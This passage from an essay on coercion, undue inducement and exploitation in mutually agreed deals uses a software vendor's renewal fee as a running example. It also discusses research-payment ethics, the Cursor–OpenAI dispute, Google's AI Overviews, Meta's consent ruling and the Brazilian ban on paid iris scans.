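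The distinction gives the mother a complaint that the surgical patient lacks, but it doesn't prove that her consent is invalid. Voiding the bargain before the millionaire has paid would also leave her child without an operation.

### The wrong done and the bad position

Michael Garnett's *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad* (2018) compares two pharmacists. One runs a private pharmacy and sells a customer urgently needed medicine for $50, a reasonable price that the customer can easily afford. The other works at a public pharmacy that must give out the medicine for free, but demands a $50 kickback before handing it over. Neither customer has much choice but to pay. Yet only the corrupt pharmacist acts wrongly, and only his customer could justifiably demand the money back.

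The difference is that one customer already had a right to the medicine. Garnett accepts that coercion depends on rights when we use the word to decide whether someone acted wrongly, whether to blame the person who gave in, or whether to hold her to an agreement. But he points out that many people also see coercion where nobody's rights are at stake. In one of his examples, a buyer offers a desperately poor person $1,000 for a kidney, far below its market price. The buyer didn't cause the poverty and the seller has no right to the buyer's money, but many people would still say the seller is coerced.

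Wertheimer answers that hard choices which don't arise from injustice "are not coercive in any important moral sense". Garnett thinks this overlooks another reason to care about coercion, that it makes a person's life go worse. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Forcing a child to eat her broccoli deprives her of the good of making her own decision, but it may still be justified. Forcing a competent adult to eat hers deprives her of the same good and also violates her right to decide. Similarly, an offer can be bad for the recipient without wronging her.

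For Garnett, the bad thing is being subject to another person's will, which is different from having few options. If a flood cut the firm's profit to 500 a month, the owner would be as poor as she is without the service, but no one would be dictating terms to her. Renewing leaves her richer than the flood would, but more subject to the vendor's will. So even if a judge finds that the vendor broke no duty, part of her complaint remains, and she could reasonably want an easier way out even if she has no claim to compensation.

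### How to check an alternative

Before deciding whether an alternative is acceptable, one has to find out what it is. The owner could ask:

- **Substitutes.** Who else could do the job, including her own staff, and would they do all of it?
- **Exit cost.** What would she have to pay or give up in order to leave?
- **Time.** How long would the switch take, and does the contract allow that long?
- **Losses meanwhile.** How much would the firm lose before the substitute worked properly, and could it survive?

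Without the service, the firm would make 500 a month at first, but this needn't last. Suppose the owner could hire new staff to retype the records, which would take eight months and cost 6,000. After that, the firm would make 3,000 a month again. If she renews, it would make 1,000 a month throughout.

For eight months, leaving costs her 500 a month compared with renewing, which comes to 4,000. With the 6,000 for retyping, she is 10,000 behind. Then she gains 2,000 a month, so she catches up after another five months. In general, leaving pays over a period of *N* months if

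*G* × (*N* − *T*) > *C* + *L* × *T*

where *T* is the number of months that the switch takes, *C* is the one-off cost, *L* is the monthly loss during the switch and *G* is the monthly gain afterwards. With the owner's figures, leaving pays over any period longer than 13 months. If the renewal runs for two years, she would be 22,000 better off by leaving.

So the owner may have a much better alternative than the vendor suggests in its letter, but only if she can get through the eight months. In that time the firm would earn 4,000 and spend 6,000. If she saved a fifth of the 54,000 she gained from the first contract, she can cover the whole 10,000. If she spent it all and no bank will lend to her, she can't take the better alternative. Some clients will also leave for good if their tax returns are late, and then the firm won't get back to 3,000.

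At little cost to itself, the vendor can change whether she has an acceptable alternative. If it kept the service running at 500 a month for eight months while she rebuilt, she would have one whatever her savings. It could also take that alternative away by refusing any term shorter than two years.

### Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, became popular partly because its users could choose among models from several companies. SpaceX bought it in August 2026, and on 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end its contract to supply Cursor with models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to cut off access on 12 November, which it described as the longest notice the contract allowed, and said that Cursor would get none of its future models. It said it was doing this because other companies owned by Elon Musk, who runs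 SpaceX, had broken their contracts with OpenAI.

Cursor had good substitutes for OpenAI's models. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said those models served about 5% of user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) adds that OpenAI's rival Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind its own models in Cursor. Truell had an obvious interest in playing down the damage, and that 5% could include the work customers cared about most. Even so, Cursor could very likely carry on without OpenAI's models.

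Developers who used OpenAI's models through Cursor had eleven weeks, and an OpenAI help page listed three ways to keep using its models in the app, such as paying OpenAI directly with their own account key. None of the three covered Cursor's own autocomplete, cloud agents, automations or command-line tool. A developer who typed requests into a chat window could switch in minutes. A team that had built automations around an OpenAI model would have had to choose another model and test everything again, which would be a nuisance but manageable for most teams.

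In the end nobody had to switch. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without giving a new end date, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), and at the end of the month SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Under the agreement, OpenAI's models stay in Grok Build, its more capable Astra model becomes available there, and SpaceX accepts stronger protections on how people may use the models and their outputs. Neither company published the financial terms.

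SpaceX accepted those protections after three months under notice, but it had other suppliers throughout, so by Olsaretti's test it probably did so voluntarily. OpenAI may also have needed the deal. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports a guess by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI didn't want to lose a popular coding tool while trying to raise revenue before a stock market listing, but nothing confirms this.

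### Publishers and Google

News publishers had a much worse alternative when Google began using their pages in 2024 to write AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ordinary search results. A publisher could tell Google not to train Gemini on its pages, but that setting didn't apply to AI Overviews, which Google treated as part of search. To keep a page out of the answers, the publisher had to either lose the preview text in its search listing or remove the page from the results.

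Google's AI summaries seem to reduce the number of readers who reach publishers' sites. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed an AI summary, against 15% of searches that didn't. The two groups of searches may have differed in other ways, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap. Suppose the summaries halve a newspaper's visits from Google, from 100,000 a month to 50,000. If the newspaper left Google's results, it would get none, so it stays, for much the same reason that the bookkeeper renews.

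Unlike the bookkeeper, the newspaper can't improve its position by waiting or saving. Google handles more than 90% of searches in the United Kingdom, and the newspaper can't move those readers to another search engine, however well it prepares. Leaving wouldn't put much pressure on Google either, because it could write the same answer from other newspapers' pages. Newspapers could put pressure on Google by all leaving together, but any newspaper that left early would lose its readers to those that stayed.

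Regulators have concentrated on publishers' lack of an acceptable alternative. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' pages for AI answers without paying them appropriately, and without letting them refuse and still appear in search. In January 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed rules that would make Google let publishers opt out of AI Overviews. Opting out would be an acceptable alternative only if it left a page's place in the ordinary results unchanged. Even then, AI answers based on competitors' pages might appear above the link of a newspaper that opted out, and its visits might not recover.

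### Consent given to a dominant company

In its July 2023 judgment in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered how market power affects consent. Germany's competition authority had objected that people couldn't use Facebook without letting Meta, its owner, collect data about their activity on other websites and apps. Meta argued, among other things, that its users had consented.

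The court held that a company's dominance doesn't by itself make its users' consent invalid. But dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they consented freely, and the company has to prove that they did. Users must be able to refuse data processing that the service doesn't require without giving up the service entirely. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without the extra processing.

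This is close to the distinction between the surgeon and the millionaire. Facebook can't show a user her friends' posts without processing some data about her, and her agreement to that is valid even if she has no acceptable alternative. Facebook doesn't need to track her across the rest of the internet to provide that service, so her agreement to tracking is valid only if she could have refused and kept the service. The ruling concerns personal data, so neither a newspaper nor a bookkeeping firm could rely on it directly to protect its business.

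It also leaves open how much a company may charge people who refuse. Meta later offered its European users a choice between paying a monthly subscription and accepting personalized advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million under a separate law on large digital platforms, finding that users weren't offered an equivalent service that used less of their data. An option to pay a fee isn't a real alternative if few users would pay it, and neither is a vendor's offer to let the bookkeeper download her records for 50,000.

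## Checking whether an attractive offer impaired judgement

Suppose the vendor also offers the bookkeeper 12,000 for the permanent right to train its AI on her working notes, which show how she prices jobs, catches mistakes and calms angry clients. If she refuses, the renewal still goes ahead and she still makes 1,000 a month. If she accepts, she gets a year's profit in one payment, but the vendor may someday sell her clients a service that does the same work.

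Refusing leaves her where she was, so the vendor has added an option and threatened nothing. Many people would still feel uneasy about the offer, and more uneasy at 50,000 than at 500. They worry about undue inducement, which means that the reward itself will cloud her judgement.

A large payment doesn't by itself show that the owner's judgement was impaired, since money is a good reason to do things. Suppose she would lose 60,000 if the vendor began competing with her. If the chance of that is 10%, her expected loss is 6,000 and 12,000 is a good price. If the chance is 30%, her expected loss is 18,000 and she should refuse. It is sensible to take a 10% risk for 12,000 but not for 2,000. The payment impairs her judgement only if it makes her believe the chance is 10% when she would otherwise have believed it was 30%.

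### The worry in research ethics

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether attractive offers impair judgement, because they pay healthy people to take experimental drugs. American rules require them to minimize the possibility of "coercion or undue influence" when they seek consent. According to the Belmont Report (1979), the ethical statement behind those rules, coercion involves an overt threat of harm, while undue influence works through an excessive or improper reward. Neither the report nor Canadian guidance specifies what sum is excessive, but *Ethical Considerations Regarding Financial Incentives in Plastic Surgery-Related Health Research* says the Canadian guidance warns against incentives large enough to encourage "reckless disregard of risks".

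The bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued in 1981 that high payments could blind people to a study's risks and tempt them to hide facts that would disqualify them. *Compensation for cures* quotes Christine Grady, who has similar worries about large sums that researchers offer simply to entice people or to make up for risk.

In 2004, Ruth Grant and Jeremy Sugarman thought most payments to research participants were harmless. They worried when payment was combined with another factor, such as the participant's dependence on the researcher, high risk, degrading research, or a principled objection that only a large sum will overcome. The bookkeeper depends on the vendor, so on their view her case deserves a closer look than a stranger's.

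Paying less doesn't remove every complaint. *Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* describes a tension in research in Kenya between offers that people with unmet needs find hard to refuse and payments so low that they exploit the volunteers. Some sponsors may choose poor places because small payments are attractive there. Because a sum that is trivial to the sponsor can be enormous to the volunteer, critics can accuse the same researcher of paying both too little and too much.

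### Emanuel's reply

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks the worry that attractive offers impair judgement is mostly unfounded. He defines an inducement as undue only if the good offered is desirable, the offer is too large to resist, it leads the recipient to judge badly, and her bad judgement exposes her to a serious risk of harm. But an ethics board must find a trial's risks reasonable before the trial can start, so even a volunteer whose judgement is impaired by the money takes a risk that a sensible person could take. If the risk is unreasonable, the board should stop the trial even when volunteers are unpaid.

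The argument is strong where a competent board exists. It also means the board doesn't have to guess how much money is too much for a person it has never met. *Compensation for cures* supports this last point by questioning whether experts can weigh the money and the risks better than a participant who understands them.

A review board judges what is reasonable for most people, so a trial that is safe on average can still be a bad idea for someone with unusual duties or beliefs. The board also assumes that volunteers describe themselves truthfully, and a drug that is safe for healthy people may not be safe for a man who hid his heart condition to join the trial. A limit on risk therefore protects people who misjudge the danger more than people who act against their values or conceal something.

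### Telling the three problems apart

To show that money makes people misjudge risk, researchers would need to give people the same information, vary the payment at random, and ask how likely they think each harm is. Higher sign-up at higher pay isn't evidence of misjudgement, because people who judged the risk perfectly would also sign up more often for more money. Better evidence would be that people who expect more money think the same study is safer, read less about its dangers, or become less sensitive to added risk.

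**Acting against settled values.** The bookkeeper may know the odds exactly but have decided years ago never to sell what her old mentor taught her. To show that the payment overrode this commitment, we would want to know what she valued before she heard the sum, and whether she stands by the sale once the excitement has worn off. Regret is weak evidence, since people also regret sensible gambles that turn out badly. A change of mind is weak evidence too, since someone who agrees to sell for 12,000 may have found out that she cared less than she thought. Letting sellers cancel for free would give better evidence. If many returned the money after a week, that would suggest the offer had rushed them.

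**Hiding facts to qualify.** A person who hides facts to qualify for an offer may have completely unimpaired judgement. The owner might know that half the notes belong to a former partner and keep quiet to get the 12,000. Researchers can look for this by comparing people's answers when a payment depends on them with their answers when it doesn't, or by checking their records.

*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, which discusses studies that deliberately infect volunteers, adds the risk that people join several studies at once. It also reports the reply that researchers can deal with each of these problems without cutting the payment, for example by testing whether volunteers understand the risks, checking their medical history, or keeping a shared register of who is in which study.

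### What the payment experiments found

In an early test published in 2004, Scott Halpern and colleagues asked 126 patients with high blood pressure how willing they would be to join hypothetical trials of a new drug, varying the payment ($100, $1,000 or $2,000), the risk of side effects, and the chance of getting a placebo. Higher payment made patients more willing and higher risk made them less willing. If the money had impaired their judgement of risk, extra risk should have put them off less at $2,000 than at $100, but the researchers found no sign of this. The study is limited because nobody took the drug or received the payment.

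In *Effectiveness and Ethics of Incentives for Research Participation* (2021), Halpern's team then tested real decisions. They randomly assigned 654 patients to be offered $0, $200 or $500 for joining a trial of ways to stop smoking, and 642 others to be offered $0, $100 or $300 for joining a trial of ways to get people walking.

| Payment offered for the smoking trial | Patients who agreed to join |
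|---|---|
| Nothing | about 22% |
| $200 | about 36% |
| $500 | about 47% |

Payment did not significantly change enrolment in the walking trial. The researchers did not find in either trial that money weakened the link between how risky patients thought the study was and whether they joined, or that it drew in poorer patients disproportionately. Patients offered more money spent about as long on the risk sections of the consent form as those offered less, and understood the trial about as well.

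*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* cites Halpern's work as a good reason to dismiss the worry that payment makes people misjudge risk. It also cites research by Cynthia Cryder and colleagues suggesting that large payments can make people more cautious, perhaps because they wonder why anybody would pay so much.

There is some evidence that people conceal information to qualify for a paid study. In 2019 Holly Fernandez Lynch and colleagues published an online experiment with more than 2,000 American adults. Some participants learned that they would qualify for a paid study only if they gave a particular answer about a recent flu vaccination. More of them gave that answer than in a comparison group whose payment didn't depend on it. But people offered $20 did not clearly lie more than people offered $5, so a lower payment might not have reduced the lying.

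Halpern's patients all received a consent form, whereas the economist Sandro Ambuehl studied what information people choose to see. In the experiments for *An Offer You Can't Refuse?* (2017), he offered participants either $3 or $30 to eat whole insects and let them choose between a video giving reasons to do it and one giving reasons not to. People offered $30 were more likely to choose the encouraging video. Being able to choose their information also made participants more willing to eat insects at any given price.

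Ambuehl explains this as sensible behaviour, although it looks like a clear case of impaired judgement. If someone offers you $30 to eat a cricket, you most want to avoid turning down something you would have tolerated, so you look for reassurance. If the offer is $3, you most want to avoid eating a cricket and hating it. In both cases, people direct their limited attention to where it is most useful to them. Those offered $30 will be disappointed more often, but they also receive more money.

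Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) found in *Who Opts In* that payment disproportionately increased participation among people who had difficulty learning about the transaction. Payment therefore changed who took part as well as what each person learned, and both changes made a worse-than-expected outcome more likely. The effect seemed stronger for transactions that were harder to understand, though the evidence was only suggestive.

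These results are compatible with Halpern's. Patients who must all go through the same consent form may judge the risks equally well whatever they are paid, but people who decide for themselves how much to find out may not. Buying data from someone through an app is usually closer to Ambuehl's setup.

These experiments are weak evidence about people who need the payment to eat. The poorer patients in Halpern's trials were poor compared with other American patients, and $500 meant less to them than it would to a family living on a few dollars a day. The experiments are also weak evidence about permanent choices, because a patient can leave a smoking trial and the unpleasantness of eating a cricket is soon over. Nobody has run a randomised trial that offers very poor people life-changing sums for something they can't take back, and an ethics board would probably refuse to approve one.

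### Brazil and the iris scans

AI companies and the businesses around them often collect data from people whom no ethics board protects. Tools for Humanity, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, runs a project called World. Its staff scan people's irises with a device called an orb and give each person a digital ID. According to The Record, the company expects the ID to help people prove they are human as AI makes it harder to tell. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reports that the company said it meant to develop the technology and sell it to others, so the scans may also have a commercial use.

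In Brazil the company rewarded people with its own cryptocurrency. Prosecutors later valued the rewards at R$300 to R$700, between a fifth and nearly half of the 2025 monthly minimum wage of R$1,518. According to Mercado&Consumo's *ANPD suspende coleta de íris em troca de criptomoedas*, more than 400,000 people had registered in São Paulo by January 2025, many of them socially vulnerable and interested only in the quick money.

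On 23 January 2025 Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Tools for Humanity to stop paying for iris scans because payment "may interfere with the free expression of will of individuals", as Free Malaysia Today's *Brazil bans Sam Altman’s Tools for Humanity from paying for iris scans* (2025) reports. Brazilian law requires consent to be free, informed and unequivocal, and sets a higher standard for biometric data. The ANPD's staff thought payment would influence vulnerable people most, and noted that the company couldn't reverse the processing afterwards. The company said it complied with Brazilian law and appealed. The ANPD's board rejected the appeal in February, and the company suspended its scanning in Brazil, as MLex's *Tools for Humanity temporarily pauses biometric data collection in Brazil* (2025) reports.

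*Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* (Sabbat, 2025) quotes several reasons given by Miriam Wimmer, the board member who wrote the opinion on the appeal. She wrote that money was often the main or only motive, that people gave little or no thought to the risks or even the purpose of the scan, and that immediate financial need made them feel compelled to agree.

Only her point about inattention concerns impaired judgement. Many people work solely for money, and their employment contracts are still considered valid. Financial need raises the separate question of whether they had an acceptable alternative. Ambuehl's work gives reason to expect inattention when a company pays people who have to find things out for themselves.

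Wimmer's evidence was that many people seemed not to know their scans were for creating a global digital identity, which she took as a sign that they had agreed only for the money. It could equally mean that the company explained the project badly, in which case unpaid volunteers would have been just as confused. The board separately found signs that the company had told people too little. Testing which of the two is right would require comparing what paid and unpaid people understood after hearing the same explanation, and there is no mention of such a comparison in the board's published reasoning.

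The authority didn't need that much proof for a temporary order. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, stressed that the order was a precaution and that staff were still examining whether the consent was valid. The board might still find the consent valid.

The company twice proposed ways to start again. In March 2025 it said that staff at the scanning sites would stop discussing the reward, and that users would claim it gradually through a separate mini-app. It also wanted to change its legal basis from consent to fraud prevention, which would have made it irrelevant whether payment impaired anybody's consent. Miola rejected both changes because people would still get money for their scans and the company had itself said that consent protected them best. The board set a fine of R$50,000 for each day that the company operated on those terms.

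In May the company proposed to pay nothing for a person's own scan, but to let her invite friends after 24 hours and earn a reward for each one who got scanned. The authority's technical staff thought this broke the direct link between scan and payment. Arthur Sabbat, another board member, disagreed, because the company would still pay only when someone new gave up biometric data. His argument is better, because people would still have to be scanned to start earning, and every user would gain a reason to play down the risks when talking to friends. The board upheld the ban in August 2025.

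Emanuel's reply doesn't easily apply to this case, since no board had checked beforehand that the scans were a reasonable risk. He would also find it odd that the authority banned the payment but allowed the scans. If a scan is too dangerous to sell, why may people give it away? Marginal Revolution's *Incentives change how we think* (2015) reproduces Ambuehl's observation that many laws likewise restrict payment for living kidney donation, while people applaud the donors.

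One answer is that payment changes who turns up. Without it, most people who get scanned will presumably want the ID for something, and so have a reason to learn what it does. Payment also attracts people who have no interest in the ID and would find its risks hard to assess. A rule against payment is a rough way to screen them out, but it also excludes people who understand what they are agreeing to and simply want the money.

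Agência Brasil's *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris* (2026) reports that São Paulo prosecutors sued Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud business in July 2026. They asked for a permanent ban on paid iris collection, deletion of the scans and at least R$240 million in collective damages. They allege that Tools for Humanity kept granting benefits through its app after the authority's order. Biometric Update's *São Paulo challenges World ID’s biometric data collection practices* adds that the case grew out of a city council inquiry, and that Amazon's cloud business said it requires customers to follow local law.

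### The income a ban takes away

If 400,000 people each received between R$300 and R$700, together they received between R$120 million and R$280 million. Much of that went to people in poor districts, because the company put its scanning sites there. Someone who understood the scan, didn't much mind it and needed the money for an electricity bill is worse off under the ban. The authority treats consent as less reliable the more a person needs the money, so its reasoning is hardest on her. She could fairly ask why being poor should take away her right to make the same deal as anybody else.

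The total probably overstates the loss. The reward was in cryptocurrency, so its value could fall, and Global Voices reports that some users had trouble with the app afterwards. A person can also sell a scan to World only once, so the ban took away a single payment rather than a steady wage. But R$500 can matter a great deal even if it is paid only once, and whether a ban leaves poor people better off overall is a further question.

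The main argument for the authority's order is that the consequences can be permanent. A person who was paid too little for a day's work can ask for more the next day, but she can't get new irises, and people who barely looked into the deal can't make up for that after someone misuses their data. That is a good reason to stop payments while investigators find out what the company does with the scans, but a weaker reason for the permanent ban the prosecutors want. If the company could show that people who are paid understand the scan as well as people who aren't, and that it can delete their data on request, the remaining objection would be that the people it paid needed the money.

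## Working out how the gains are divided

Suppose the renewal letter passes every test so far. The vendor has threatened nothing, the owner could close the firm and take a decent job elsewhere, and nobody has clouded her judgment with a large reward. She can still object that 4,000 a month is too much. If she is right, the renewal is mutually advantageous exploitation, meaning exploitation that both sides agree to and gain from. Theft and fraud are easier to condemn because they leave the victim worse off. The owner has gained, so her complaint depends on what share of the gains is fair.

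### Computing the surplus

The surplus is the total that both sides gain over their fallbacks. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone would sell an old television for $50 or more, and a buyer would pay at most $100. The surplus is $50 whatever price they agree on, and the price only determines how they split it.

With the service, the firm earns 5,000 a month. Take away the 200 that the service costs the vendor and the 500 that the firm would make alone, and the surplus is 4,300. (The vendor would make nothing from this customer without a deal, so its own fallback is zero.) At a fee of 4,000 the vendor gains 3,800 and the firm gains 500. An equal split would give each side 2,150, which means a fee of 2,350. In general,

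equal-split fee = (*E* + *C* − *D*) / 2

where *E* is what the firm earns with the service, *C* is the vendor's cost and *D* is the firm's fallback. The first two are easy to look up, but there are several candidates for the third.

| Firm's fallback | Surplus | Equal-split fee | Firm's profit at that fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, if the service stops today | 4,300 | 2,350 | 2,650 |
| 1,917, the average over two years if she can afford to rebuild | 2,883 | 1,642 | 3,358 |
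| 2,500, if the vendor had left her a usable copy of her records | 2,300 | 1,350 | 3,650 |
| 3,000, before the firm bought the service | 1,800 | 1,100 | 3,900 |

Whenever the firm's fallback drops by 100, the equal-split fee rises by 50. A vendor that always splits the gains equally can therefore still profit from worsening its customers' fallbacks. Its service and costs are the same in every row, but its "fair" fee more than doubles between the old fallback and today's.

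The vendor could argue that it was underpaid for three years, which might justify a few months at the new fee of 4,000 but not a two-year contract. At the original fee of 500, the firm took 1,500 of an 1,800 surplus each month, more than an equal share. Over three years it gained 54,000 and the vendor 10,800. At the new fee, the firm makes 2,000 a month less than it once made alone and the vendor gains 3,800, so their total gains would be equal after about seven and a half months. After two years, the vendor's total would be 102,000 and the firm's 6,000. Nobody told the owner that the vendor would later recover the discount.

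### Equal shares and the desert

The hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water is a problem for the idea that gains should be split equally, even when everyone agrees on what each side would have without the deal. Suppose she values staying alive at $1 million. The seller gives up almost nothing and gains $1,000, which is 0.1% of the surplus, while she gets the other 99.9%. If taking the larger share made someone an exploiter, she would be exploiting him. An equal split would raise the price to about $500,000.

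Measuring her gain by what she can pay doesn't help much. If she has only $10,000, the seller still takes just a tenth of the surplus. Equal shares work fairly well for a television, but the more someone needs a thing, the more the standard allows the seller to charge. If a firm would lose $50,000 a month without its bookkeeping service, the vendor could charge about $25,000 for something that costs it $200. Few current theories of exploitation rely on equal shares.

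### Nash's bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that rational bargainers would choose the division that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. At a fee of 4,000 the product is 500 × 3,800, or 1.9 million. At 2,350 it is 2,150 × 2,150, or about 4.6 million, the largest possible.

Here Nash's answer is the same as an equal split, because in this example every unit of money is worth the same to both sides. Suppose instead that the owner's satisfaction grows with the square root of her profit, so that an extra 100 means more to her when she has little. The product is then largest at a fee of about 2,680. She settles for less because going without a deal would hurt her more. This may be how bargaining really works, but it is an odd way to judge fairness, since her need becomes a reason to charge her more.

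Nash showed that only his solution meets four conditions: neither side could gain without the other losing, the units used to measure satisfaction make no difference, bargainers in identical positions gain equally, and removing options they wouldn't have chosen anyway changes nothing. Brian Barry also supported it, arguing that if the two sides hired an arbitrator, each would veto anyone likely to give it less than it could get by bargaining, so an arbitrator acceptable to both would end up close to Nash's solution.

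But Barry's arbitrator accepts each side's fallback, however it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a traveller who will sell her phone for as little as $100, because a burglar has emptied her hotel room and she needs cash at once. Given time, she might get as much as $1,000. Her only buyer would pay up to $200, so the Nash price is $150. The arbitrator would be dividing gains that come from her bad luck, and the burglary helps set the price even though the buyer had no part in it. People can also treat each other fairly without being rational in Nash's sense, as when two people each foolishly waste the same share of their gains.

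A natural repair is to set the fallback where it would have been without the wrong. Ferguson (2013) builds a theory on this idea in *The Paradox of Exploitation*. He argues that a voluntary deal that benefits both parties is exploitative when an earlier, uncorrected violation of one party's property rights has lowered her fallback, so that she gets less from the deal and the other party gets more. The other party must also correctly believe this. If past violations weakened both parties, the one they weakened less is the exploiter.

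Under this theory, if the owner has a property right in her records and the vendor blocked her from exporting them, she moves from the top row of the table to the third, and the equal-split fee drops from 2,350 to 1,350. But if nobody violated her rights, her fallback stays at 500 and the vendor isn't exploiting her at any fee, even 4,499.

### The price in a competitive market

Another tradition ignores the surplus and judges a price by what the thing normally sells for. Aquinas seems to have meant the going market price when he wrote of a just price, and John Locke certainly did. Locke thought that if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for one because he can't refuse.

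Real markets can be unfair too, so Alan Wertheimer uses a hypothetical one, with competing sellers and with buyers who are well informed and under no special pressure. This gives a sensible price for the bottle in the desert, which is its usual price plus something for carrying it there. For the bookkeeping firm, the best evidence is what the vendor charges a new customer who still has her staff and could walk away. If that is 600, then the vendor is charging the other 3,400 of the renewal fee because the firm can't walk away.

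The vendor might answer that all its rivals start low and raise their fees later, so 4,000 is the market price for a customer in her fourth year. But an informed buyer would have known about the later fee when she signed the first contract and would have bargained over it or kept a bookkeeper on. The vendor's answer would be much stronger if it had published its renewal prices from the start.

Wertheimer's conditions may exclude too much. People who spend years acquiring information may fairly charge for it, as universities do. Pressure is often harmless too. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and the seller needn't give her a discount for being hungry. The case looks different if she is starving, or if somebody stole her lunch. So the strength and source of the pressure matter, and we seem to need a theory of justice to say which kinds are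 acceptable before we can name a price. Wertheimer says only that his price is not exploitative, and allows that it may still be unjust.

Marxists object more broadly that even a perfectly competitive economy can exploit workers who own nothing but their labour. Some earlier economists defined exploitation as paying a worker less than the value of what she adds to output, which can't happen under perfect competition. It seems wrong to settle that dispute by definition.

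### Basic needs

Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder ask whether the weaker party gets enough. They argue that a person with unmet basic needs has a claim to help, and that an exploiter treats those needs as a chance to make money. On this view, a sweatshop wage is unfair if workers cannot live on it, however little profit the factory makes.

If the owner needs 1,500 a month to live on and the firm is her only income, the highest acceptable fee is 3,500. If she marries someone with a good salary, a fee of 4,000 becomes acceptable, though the service and its price are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises similar doubts about whether each customer of a woman who sells apples must pay enough to feed her for a day, and whether he owes less if she has many customers. Two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs, and a rich man can buy another rich man's yacht at an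 unfair price.

If the vendor's duty not to exploit the owner applies however her need arose, it would also be easy for her to exploit the vendor. An owner who knows that the vendor must always leave her 1,500 could gamble her savings and let the vendor cover the loss. Needs do seem to affect how serious an unfair deal is, and cases where people can't afford food deserve attention first, but needs are less help in finding the fair price between two businesses.

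### Past injustice and Roemer's withdrawal test

Hillel Steiner holds that someone exploits you if he gains more from a deal, and you gain less, than you each would have without some earlier injustice. He needn't have committed the injustice himself. If a worker accepts $2 an hour because somebody unjustly shut her out of other jobs, her employer exploits her. If she earns $2 only because few people want her skills, he doesn't, even if she can buy very little with it.

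John Roemer applies a similar idea to whole groups. He imagines a group leaving society and taking certain assets with it. In the version of his test for capitalist exploitation that Vrousalis (2013), in *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, sets out, one group exploits another when three things are true:

1. The exploited group would be better off if it left with its own skills and an equal share, per person, of everything that can be owned and transferred.
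2. The exploiting group would be worse off if it left on the same terms.
3. The exploiting group would also be worse off if the others left with only what they now own.

For this test, the vendor and forty customers like the bookkeeper form a small society. Because software can be copied, each customer could leave with a working copy and her records, and pay the 200 running cost herself. She would then make 4,800 a month instead of 1,000. If all the customers left, with or without copies, the vendor would lose 152,000 a month, so all three conditions hold. But they also hold at the original fee of 500, when she made 4,500 a month, so by this test the vendor was exploiting its customers even when it charged them very little.

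In another version, which Roemer calls feudal exploitation, people leave only with what is already theirs. Serfs whose lord gives them nothing useful in return for their rent would do better leaving with their own land and labour. If the customers' own property includes usable records, each could leave and make 2,500. That is better than renewing at 4,000 but much worse than the original contract, so the vendor is an exploiter now and wasn't before. The feudal version seems closer to the owner's complaint. To prefer the other version, we would have to think that the customers deserve a share of the software, and the calculation ignores whatever the vendor spent on writing it.

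Critics say that exploitation doesn't require past injustice. Matt Zwolinski gives the example of someone who strands himself in the desert through bad planning and must hand over everything he owns to be rescued. He also argues that past injustice isn't enough to make a deal exploitative. If an arsonist burns down your house, the builder who replaces it at the normal price profits from a crime without exploiting you. A defender of Steiner's view could reply that justice requires us to rescue even careless people, so refusing to rescue them would be the injustice. That reply is more convincing when someone gets into danger by accident, such as by falling overboard, than when they choose to jump.

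### Why some theorists add a second condition

Applied strictly, most of these standards make almost every purchase unfair. Ferguson (2020), in *Are we all exploiters?*, uses his own bus ride as an example. The trip is worth more to him when he has a class to teach or it's raining, so the fare that would split the gains fairly changes from day to day, while the actual fare stays the same. On most days, either he or the bus company gets too much, and nobody can tell which. The same problem arises if fairness depends on history, since few possessions have a past free of injustice. If exploitation were only unfair exchange, we would all be exploiting somebody or being exploited every day, without knowing who was at fault.

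We might keep the word "exploitation" for the most lopsided deals, or for deals with the most vulnerable people. Ferguson doubts that either restriction will work. Rag-pickers are often poorer than sweatshop workers, but sweatshops seem to exploit people in a way that the trade in rags doesn't. He concludes that both restrictions leave something out.

For Vrousalis that ingredient is domination, which replaces unfairness altogether. Suppose someone finds a man in a pit and could easily pull him out, but will do it only for a million euros or his signature on a sweatshop contract. The rescuer exploits the man even if he had turned down cheap insurance against exactly this, so that on a common view of fairness his disadvantage is his own fault. Vrousalis argues that the rescuer does wrong by treating another person's weakness as an opportunity to get rich.

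Arneson's sandwich seller, who profits from hunger at a fair price, is the obvious objection. Ferguson raises the same objection to the pit case. If the rescuer asked a fair price, few people would still call him an exploiter, which suggests that the problem was the million euros. And if the man had climbed a fence, ignored a sign stating the price and jumped in, we could make him pay something for his recklessness without letting the rescuer charge whatever he likes. Similarly, the owner's decision to let her staff go may justify some increase in the fee, but not just any increase.

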